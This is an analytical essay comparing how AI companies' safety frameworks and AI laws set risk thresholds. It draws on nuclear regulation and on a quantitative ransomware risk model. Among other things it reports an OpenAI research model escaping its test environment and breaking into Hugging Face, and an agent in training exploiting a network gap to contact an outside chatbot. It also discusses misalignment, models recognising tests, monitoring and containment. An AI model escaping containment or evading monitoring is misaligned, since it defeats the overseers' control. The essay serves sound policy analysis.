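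The two numbers in the policy are both in the threshold for automated research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. If a team cost $1 billion a year, AI that did the same work for $4 billion would count.

The other way to cross the threshold is for the rate of progress to double, at least partly because of automation. The baseline is the fastest progress that Anthropic has seen made without much help from AI over at least three generations of models. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

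Both numbers measure capability or its effect on research. A company could know them exactly and still not know whether the risk of a disaster was 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, because the risk also depends on who controls the models, how well the safeguards work and what rivals do.

These thresholds have already been hard to define. Anthropic's February text referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity of each researcher. Anthropic chose the first meaning in April. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much. The company says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", which shows that defining a number in terms of capability doesn't guarantee that anyone can measure it.

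Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December 2026, when Anthropic last updated its policy page. Anthropic may have activated part of the policy since the summer. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item, cites a November Financial Times report that it had.

### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development can continue. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission.

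Anthropic weighs risks against benefits, and may argue that its models add relatively little to the danger from other companies' models. If this argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the trust must approve the risk report too, and Anthropic must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts a moderate increase in a plant's risk of core damage only if the total risk is already low. By contrast, the argument that an AI company adds little risk is most useful to the company when the total is high, because its own share then looks small by comparison. Anthropic promises to say openly if it considers the absolute risk significant, which at least lets readers see when it is making this argument.

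### A "low" risk of catastrophe

When Anthropic introduced its risk reports in February, it said that they would "quantify risk". But its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses words rather than numbers for its main claims about misalignment (a model having goals that its developers did not intend). For example, it rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

The argument rests on eight claims. Anthropic considers its models unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing, and considers the expected harm from known misalignment low. It thinks severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that if it existed, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The other claims cover misalignment that appears only in certain situations, tampering by people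 and whether Anthropic has considered the right threats.

Separating the claims lets a critic dispute one without disputing the whole. For example, Anthropic supports the claim about undiscovered misalignment with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained these models, and direct tests of their behaviour. It considers the training experiments weaker evidence than the direct tests.

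Claims stated in words are difficult to combine, though. Suppose one reader takes a "very unlikely" chance of hidden misalignment to mean 1%, and a "somewhat likely" chance that the safeguards would contain it to mean 80%. The chance that hidden misalignment exists and the safeguards fail to contain it is then 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.2%. Another reader takes the same words to mean 10% and 55%, and gets 0.10 × 0.45 = 4.5%, more than twenty times as high. The intelligence analysts who disagreed about a "serious possibility" likewise took a single phrase to mean different probabilities.

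Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, or they might change suddenly as they grow. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. A model may well catch a mistake in an argument, but its approval is weak evidence that the model itself can be trusted.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026, and its best guess was also that the risk was low. It based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence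 suggested.

The reason a risk is rated low matters as much as the rating. If a model is rated low-risk because it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, the rating is little evidence of how well its safeguards work, and it would not carry over to a more capable successor. Anthropic's policy allows for this to some extent. Under the policy, an argument that the risk is low may rely heavily on limited capabilities when sabotage first becomes plausible, but should add evidence about monitoring and the model's behaviour as the risk gets harder to rule out.

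### OpenAI reaches its highest threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must have such safeguards during development too. A Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice.

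On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the higher threshold for cybersecurity, Critical. Given suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, without a human directing the individual steps. OpenAI had paused work on Astra in August because the model might have reached this level, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

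This is good evidence that a capability threshold can affect an important commercial decision. OpenAI did not need to know how many criminals would use Astra or what damage they would do before it stopped to strengthen the safeguards. In computer security, by contrast, a firm can put a risk in the red square without changing what it does.

But in July an unreleased OpenAI research model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. A capability threshold can't trigger safeguards in time if the company doesn't recognise the capability until after the damage is done.

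OpenAI responded with monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. It also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer fitted its models. Anthropic had rewritten its policy when it became difficult to rule out that a model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds. Both companies may have learned that their old rules were poor, or they may have relaxed rules that were about to become expensive. Outsiders could tell the difference more easily if the companies had stated how much risk they would accept, because the companies could then replace a safeguard without changing that limit.

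### Probabilities that stay inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with AI laws, goes somewhat further. OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The framework also gives a figure for severity: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

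OpenAI says that it estimates likelihood, but it does not state its limits as probabilities. It compares each model with tiers described in words, such as "meaningful" help for a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon. Readers therefore cannot tell which estimate would be too high.

Companies even measure uplift from different baselines. For known biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A later baseline would reduce the measured uplift of the same model, because it would already include some help from AI.

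OpenAI builds in a margin for error. It treats the result of a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to get better results from it. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Both precautions are sensible, and neither requires estimating a probability.

### From thresholds to safety cases

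On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning of their most advanced models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and learns from scores. Ideally, the documents would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

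The first guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaved. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that nobody has seen before.

A safety case, like the "strong argument" in Anthropic's policy, lets a developer choose its own evidence, which suits a field where last year's test may be useless today. But "safe enough" still needs a definition. A nuclear engineer can compare a reactor's estimated frequency of core damage with a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year. A reviewer of an AI safety case has to judge whether the argument is sound and, unless someone has already decided, how much remaining risk is tolerable.

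OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company now handles its models. A model moves from research to use by staff to public release, and must pass a safety review before each move. If the evidence falls short of OpenAI's standard, the company may stop training or withhold the model, according to a Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group can check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

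The statement gives its most precise numbers for how fast the safeguards work. On 20 September, an AI agent in training used a gap in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A central control system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

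Such figures resemble the diesel generator records that made nuclear PRA possible more closely than anything in the thresholds does. If OpenAI counted how often monitoring missed an escape attempt and how often a stop order failed, it could begin to estimate the chance of both failing together. The comparison is limited because a model, unlike a generator, may look for weaknesses in the system that tests it. OpenAI has groups of its strongest models try to break out of their containment, which should make the tests more realistic.

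OpenAI has since proposed that companies adopt limits together. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan that would require developers to show, at each successive threshold, that their safeguards are adequate. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold, but it does not say what the threshold should be. Shared rules would address Anthropic's worry about stopping alone, but perplexity is another measure of capability, and an indirect one.

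### Limits defined by outcomes

In its framework of February 2025, Meta instead started with catastrophic outcomes, such as an attacker using AI to carry out every stage of a break-in at a large, well-protected company, and worked back to the scenarios that could cause them. If a model would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios, Meta classed it as a critical risk and would stop developing it. If a model would significantly help someone carry out a scenario but not enable it, Meta classed it as a high risk and would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk.

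Nuclear analysts also start with outcomes when they build a fault tree, and doing so stops a company from testing abilities that lead to no plausible harm. But Meta did not assign probabilities to the steps leading to those outcomes. The word "uniquely" also made the limit depend on what else was available. If a rival's model already allowed the same attack, a second model with the same ability would hardly count as uniquely enabling it, even though it might give many more people access to that ability.

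Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework came closer to defining its thresholds in terms of risk. Its critical capability levels are points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. Several of them refer to additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is a quantity, but Google did not give a number for it. Google judged whether a model had reached a level mainly by testing the model's capabilities.

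### xAI's limits on test answers

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, was the one company that set numerical limits for releasing a model. Under its August 2025 framework, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, for example about biological weapons. It also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a published test of whether a model will say things it believes to be false when pressured to.

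These limits are easier to check than "significantly more likely", because anyone with access to the model and the questions can run the test and see whether the model passes. Unlike some statements in these frameworks, they are also limits that xAI could fail to meet.

Still, a benchmark rate is the share of a particular set of questions that a model gets wrong, or in this case answers when it should refuse, so it depends on who chose the questions. Suppose two models each answer 40 of 1,000 restricted questions, or 4%. The first answers questions that any textbook covers, while the second answers questions about the step where people trying to make a weapon most often fail. Both models pass, even though the second is far more dangerous.

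The rate also leaves out everything outside the test. Suppose 200 people a year seriously seek help with a weapon and all keep trying until they get an answer. If one in 50 has the necessary skills and materials, and one in 100 of those succeeds, the expected number of successful attacks is 200 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.04 a year. If 2,000 people try, it is 0.4 a year, but the model's score is still 4%.

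Halving the score might achieve little in this example. If attempts are independent, a person needs 25 tries on average to get an answer from a model that answers 4% of the time, and 50 tries if it answers 2% of the time. The extra tries would discourage some people and give the company more time to notice the others, but they would not halve the number of attacks if most attackers were patient.

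The limit on lying is even harder to connect to harm. A model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass. Nobody knows how the chance of losing control of a model changes as that figure falls from 49% to 10%, and the test provides little information about a model that behaves honestly whenever it recognises a test. The two numbers are useful as minimum standards for a product. To turn either into a risk threshold, xAI would need evidence about attackers, safeguards and consequences that no benchmark provides.

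### Measurable capabilities and unstated risks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria for good risk management. The totals ranged from 8% to 35%. A company could have raised its score to 52% by adopting the best practice among the twelve frameworks on every criterion. Almost all of the companies left their risk tolerance vague, did not state which capabilities would make them pause development, and did not search systematically for unknown risks.

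The scores predate Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's safety cases. Some of the newer changes, such as external reviews of risk reports, would probably raise a company's score, while the weaker promise to pause might lower it. The scores also measure what a company wrote down, so a firm with excellent practices but a brief document would score badly.

The companies still have a serious case for using capability thresholds. They can test a model now, while estimating harm also requires guesses about terrorists, laboratories and public health systems. That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and a figure such as 0.3% would look much more reliable than it was. The sixfold buffer supports this argument, because Anthropic put that number in its policy before it could measure the quantity and had to remove it a year later.

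The strength of this case depends on how well companies can measure capabilities, and that has become harder. Anthropic now finds some thresholds subjective, and OpenAI underestimated the model that got out. Capability thresholds also reflect an indirect judgement about risk. A company that accepts one level of help with weapons but not the next has decided how much danger it will tolerate. Critics want the company to disclose that decision so that others can dispute it.

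A stated probability of catastrophe would be as hard to check against events as the hospital's ransomware estimate, but it would help in deciding how much evidence a company needs. Suppose a safety case depends on monitoring that catches sabotage. If testers stage 100 independent attempts and the monitors catch every one, the testers can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 3%. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, they would need roughly 3,000 attempts without a miss. A reviewer could therefore see that 100 attempts are too few to support a claim of 1 in 1,000, but couldn't judge whether they are enough if the company only claimed that the rate was "low". The result would still apply only to the kinds of sabotage the testers thought to stage.

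## What AI laws ask for in numbers

No AI law in the EU, California or New York requires a company to put a number on the chance that its model will cause a catastrophe. The EU comes closest, because companies that sign its code of practice must estimate the probability of serious harm, though they can give the estimate in words. These companies may release a model only if they judge the risk acceptable.

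### What the EU Code requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" (quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025). These are, broadly, large-scale harms that such models could cause across the EU. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm but sets no rules for how to express either.

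The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the safety duties of companies that sign. For each systemic risk, a company must:

- estimate the probability and severity of the harm;
- define tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached;
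- use the tiers, with a safety margin, to decide whether the risk is acceptable;
- go ahead with the model only if it is.

Every signatory to the Code has to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that following the Code creates a presumption of compliance, but the Code itself says that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of it.

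The Code lets companies express their risk estimates as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, and the estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". One example is a matrix entry that reads "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". Another gives a percentage range and a range of damage in euros. *Global AI Governance Overview* lists "quantitative risk indicators" among the Code's requirements, but the final measures on estimating and accepting risk don't include any.

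The Code is stricter about tiers in that they must be measurable. They must also be "defined in terms of model capabilities", though a company may add estimates of risk. A company whose only limit for the four compulsory risks was a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of disaster would therefore not comply.

### What changed between drafts

The earlier *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) left more room for limits based on harm.

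| | Second draft, December 2024 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk estimates | Quantitative or qualitative | The same, with a matrix in words as an example |
| Basis for the tiers | Capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm, expected use or a mixture | Capabilities, with risk estimates as an optional addition |
| Comparison between companies | Tiers on a fixed, comparable scale "where possible" | No common scale for the tiers |
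| Performance indicators | Numerical targets | None |

The numerical targets measured how well a company did its paperwork and testing. One target was for 75% of the evaluations in a company's report to show high validity. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped these indicators and says not to expect them in the final version. None of them was a probability of harm, so losing the comparable scale probably mattered more. Officials could have used that scale to see whether one company accepted ten times as much risk as another.

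### Would a risk matrix be enough?

A company assessing whether its new model could help people make biological weapons might rate the probability "unlikely" and the impact "high", which its risk matrix colours yellow. That rating would satisfy the duty to estimate the risk.

The company still needs a measurable tier, so it bases one on a laboratory exercise. A model reaches the tier if novices who use it complete at least 80% of the steps. In the test they complete 50%, and the company adds 15 percentage points for abilities its testers may have missed. The total of 65% is below the threshold, so the company declares the risk acceptable, although none of these numbers measures how likely an attack is.

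A matrix and a capability test would therefore probably be enough, although the Code also requires estimation methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". If the leading companies began to use probability models, officials could argue that a purely verbal matrix no longer met this standard. A company using one would reply that the Code lists such a matrix as an example, which would be a strong defence today.

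The company must also decide whether its *overall* systemic risk is acceptable, and ratings in words can't be added up. Suppose it rates all four compulsory risks "unlikely". If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 4% if "unlikely" means 1% for each risk, and about 34% if it means 10%. The company's report must also compare the risk with and without safeguards, and "unlikely" might describe both, even if the safeguards cut the chance from 8% to 1%.

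To rule out a verbal matrix, the Code would have to require companies to state the probability of each harm as a numerical range. That alone would not limit the risk, because a company could report a range of 0.1% to 5% and call it acceptable. The Code would also have to require companies to set the highest probability they would accept, and to stop if the top of the range went above it.

The Code does require one kind of numerical forecast. Companies must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a probability distribution or a range of dates, but the range doesn't need a probability attached, and without one nobody can check its calibration. If companies attached probabilities, officials could check the calibration of these forecasts within a few years, which they can't do for an estimate of catastrophe. The forecasts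 could also help with the safety margin, which must take account of how accurate similar assessments have been.

### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The duties in the Act have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order companies to correct problems and fine them, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

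These powers make the measurable parts of an assessment more important, because officials with access to a model can repeat the laboratory exercise and check whether novices complete only 50% of the steps. Officials could presumably also ask the company what range it means by "unlikely". None of the powers changes the format of a risk estimate.

It is unclear how often they will do so. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Unlike US nuclear regulators, who license reactors before they can operate, EU officials don't license models before release, so they depend heavily on what companies tell them. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the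 break-in from a company blog post.

### California's numbers for severity

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets numerical thresholds for how severe a catastrophe must be. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model giving expert-level help with a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

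The law's only terms for likelihood are "foreseeable" and "material". Suppose one model has a 1 in 100 chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills 60 people, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance. The expected deaths are 0.6 and 0.0006 a year, but the law has no probability threshold for deciding whether both risks are material. The severity threshold can give odd results. A 50% chance per year of an incident that harms 40 people and does little damage falls outside the definition, even though the expected number of victims is 20 a year.

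The law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they plan to limit catastrophic risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The framework must describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose such a risk. The law doesn't require them to state how likely a catastrophe is or to set a maximum likelihood.

A risk matrix could satisfy SB 53 more easily than it could satisfy the EU Code. The company would label the top impact category "more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage", describe the capabilities that put a model in each square, and explain what it does when a model lands in a red one. It would then have to follow its own document. To stop a matrix from being enough, lawmakers would need to replace "material" with a probability, or require companies to publish the one they use. Either change would probably take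 a new law, because the final bill dropped a rule-making power for the attorney general and left a state department to make recommendations to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

SB 53 may discourage companies from giving numbers because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company published a probability of 0.1% when its own staff had estimated 2%, critics could point to the discrepancy, whereas "low" could describe both estimates. The law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, which should protect an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong, but a cautious lawyer might still prefer to say "low".

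New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That was a limit on risk, although "unreasonable" is no more precise than "material". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies instead on published frameworks and incident reports. A matrix that satisfied California's law would probably satisfy New York's too, and preventing that would require the same change of wording.

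### How companies have responded

The documents companies have written for these laws mostly use numbers where the laws already do. For example, the severity figures in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* are almost the same as those in SB 53. Anthropic's separate compliance framework sorts cyber risks into tiers. It considers how novel and persistent an attack is and how much of it the model automates, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

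METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* is a template for companies that want to follow the EU Code, based on the Code's third draft. It would treat a model as an unacceptable risk without safeguards if the model "significantly increases the likelihood of success" for non-experts who try to make weapons capable of killing more than 100 people. The template lists tests a company could use, but METR warns that their scores don't clearly correspond to real-world harm. METR did not have the template reviewed for legal compliance and doesn't present it as ideal. Still, it shows that a careful reader of the draft Code could arrive at a threshold with a number of deaths but no probability.

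*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, says that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer, Bateman and colleagues are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment. They see the law as a way to generate evidence, with companies designing their own risk management and the government checking their claims. But they also say that California needs to get better at evaluating models, and they treat the level of detail in a framework as a choice the state still has to make. California could therefore press for clearer estimates without changing the law, though it might not be able to require them.

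### Two proposals still open

The White House may soon add standards. On 3 December 2026 it said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The standards follow from a voluntary accord the companies signed with President Trump in September. The numbers announced so far are deadlines, and it is not yet clear whether the standards will include others.

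The wording of these laws will strongly affect what companies measure. If a law only requires a company to "assess and document" its risks, an auditor can confirm that it filled in a matrix and followed its procedures. But a company that has to show how often its controls fail will need to count the failures.

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation that would go further. Developers would have to assess their risks and accept outside testing, and the government could block risky training. The outline's most specific number is a delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Developers could meet the duty to assess risk with a risk matrix unless the law required probabilities. The power to block training might create more demand for probabilities, since officials would need to explain why one training run was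 too risky and another wasn't.

### Should the law require a number?

The best reason to leave the format open is that nobody yet knows how to produce a good number. *Trust but Verify* warns that governments may entrench bad policies by acting too early or leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds little stable scientific consensus. If the law required a probability anyway, companies would supply one, but it might be no better than the loss figures that US agencies calculated under the 1978 rules at great expense and for little benefit.

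Companies also have an interest in flexible rules. An unsigned comment in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, objected to compulsory outside testing partly because "AI evaluation science and standards are nascent". That was true, but the argument would also suit any company that wanted less scrutiny. *Trust but Verify* has an author who has since joined Anthropic and an adviser who has since joined OpenAI, but it argues for verification, which a company would be unlikely to do out of self-interest.

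By contrast, Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative, even when the estimates are uncertain, "so that we know when we are approaching them". They find that most company thresholds lack a specific account of how harm would occur, and that government thresholds are vague. When rules don't specify a format for thresholds, each company also decides how much risk to accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the EU Code at least makes companies fix their criteria in advance, so they can't adjust them just before a release. They can revise them at other times if they record what they changed and why. But if the criteria are in words, a company can start accepting more risk without changing the text.

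Regulators could avoid most of the objections to compulsory numbers by letting companies keep their risk matrices but requiring them to state the probability range behind each word, as in "unlikely (1% to 10% a year)". The EU Code already accepts this format. The rule would take companies very little work, and it would show when two of them meant different things by the same word. It would not make either estimate right, and companies might choose ranges so wide that they could hardly be wrong. But a regulator could at least see from a range of 0.01% to 50% how little the company knew.

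## Attempts to put probabilities on harm from AI

If a regulator asked an AI company what probability range it meant by "unlikely", the company would need a method for estimating one. Researchers have proposed several since 2024. The most detailed method puts dollar figures on nine kinds of cyberattack, but its developers advise against basing decisions on those figures yet.

### From a limit on risk to a limit on capability

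Koessler and colleagues want companies to derive their capability thresholds from a limit on risk. A company would trace the ways a model could lead to a particular harm and work out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit.

In the earlier example, twenty groups each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of making a weapon, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2%. If the company will accept an increase of one percentage point, that chance can rise to 3%, and each group's chance can rise from 0.1% to about 0.15%. The capability threshold is then the test result that corresponds to a 1.5-fold uplift. If there are only two groups, the same limit allows a sixfold uplift. The company has to judge how many groups there are to set the threshold, but after that it only has to test its models.

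Koessler and colleagues don't want decisions to rest on such estimates alone. They point out that the figures are unreliable and that people may be tempted to produce low ones. Setting any limit also requires value judgments about how to weigh a model's benefits against its harms, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do when all of these are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to make those judgments, and they would give risk estimates a more direct role if the estimates became more reliable.

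British nuclear regulation suggests one way to use a rough estimate. It treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Risks between these limits, which are a hundredfold apart, are left to judgement, so the estimate is used to decide only the clear cases.

### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, published a method for producing such estimates. It has six steps:

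1. Choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gave about 560 possible cyber scenarios. The team modelled nine, favouring realistic ones with historical precedents in which AI seemed likely to help.
2. Split each scenario into factors that an expert can estimate.
3. Estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose tests that show what an AI model can do. The team used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which is based on real software flaws that people reported for a reward.
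5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve the tests up to a certain difficulty.
6. Run a Monte Carlo simulation on the experts' ranges to get a distribution of the expected yearly loss.

For each scenario, the simulation repeatedly calculates one product:

Expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that every step succeeds × damage per success

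FAIR has almost the same structure, with the first two factors combined into one. The main addition to FAIR is the link to AI tests, which lets the team estimate the effect of a model that doesn't exist yet.

The team also tested whether outside reviewers would scrutinize its figures. It gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer.

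### One kind of ransomware attack, with and without AI

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the nine cyber scenarios. In one, gangs of about ten people rent ransomware from a larger criminal group. They break into businesses with 75 to 250 employees through unpatched software flaws, copy the data and then encrypt it.

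Nobody has a register of such gangs, so the team started from a rough figure of 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware and assumed that 200 were gangs of the right size. It then assumed that 40% of these attacked businesses of this size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range of one to 40.

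The team estimated that each gang makes 200 attempts a year. To succeed, the gang has to get in (60%), run its software (50%), gain administrator rights (70%), find the valuable data (85%), spread to other machines (65%), collect the data (90%), keep in contact with its software (90%), send the data out (85%) and scramble the victim's systems (80%). Each percentage is the estimated chance that a step works if the earlier ones did, and multiplying them gives each attempt a 6.4% chance of success.

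A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so the average ransom cost across all victims is $165,000.

The first column of this table gives the team's baseline. The other two columns come from multiplying the team's most likely values for attackers who use AI, counting the ransom only for the roughly one in three victims expected to pay.

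| | No useful AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance that every step succeeds | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Successful attacks per year | 128 | 282 | 623 |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Product | $102 million | $258 million | $590 million |

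On these figures, the AI of October 2025 multiplies the damage by about two and a half. Most of the increase comes from a higher chance of success, which results from modest changes. For example, the chance of getting in rises from 60% to 66%, and the chance of running the software rises from 50% to 61%.

The table shows how the calculation works, but the simulation's most likely total for the middle column is lower than the table's, at $103 million. The baseline of $102 million is a simple product, while the simulation includes many draws in which some steps are much harder than expected. The chance of getting in, for instance, has a most likely value of 66% but a 90% range from 18% to 93%. Multiplying nine random values from such ranges usually gives less than multiplying the nine most likely ones, so the small gap between the simulated total and the baseline doesn't mean that AI adds nothing.

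The simulation's estimates of the total expected yearly loss ranged from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion with the AI of October 2025, a 200-fold difference, and from $30 million to $2.9 billion with AI that solves every task. A company with a limit of $500 million a year could use the most likely value to argue that its expected loss was well below the limit, while a critic could use the top of the range to argue that it was above.

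Comparisons are probably more reliable than totals. If there are 30 gangs rather than ten, all three totals are a third of what they should be, but their ratios stay the same. The team therefore thinks its results may be useful for setting priorities, but does not recommend basing decisions on the exact figures.

The middle column is also out of date. It describes AI that solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. Astra has since crossed OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold, so the right-hand column is probably closer to current AI. Once models solve every task in a test, the test can't measure further improvement, and SaferAI would need harder tests and a new set of expert estimates.

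### Nine experts and five simulated ones

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a modified Delphi study, in which people make estimates alone, discuss them as a group and then revise them alone. For each factor and level of AI, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Forecasters with strong track records led the discussion.

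Each expert had to give 50 such sets of answers per round for the ransomware scenario alone. A study like this can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and computer crime, so the human experts worked on only that scenario out of the nine.

They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Some of this may be because a probability can't exceed 100%, whereas the number of gangs has no obvious upper limit.

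In the discussion, several experts doubted that AI would bring in many new gangs, because the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation was being accepted by other criminals. LockBit, one such operation, had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts thought newcomers could use old ransomware code and work alone. The experts also disagreed about whether AI that was good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

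Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was only a third of the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average. The correlation ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts seemed much more aware than others that they might be wrong.

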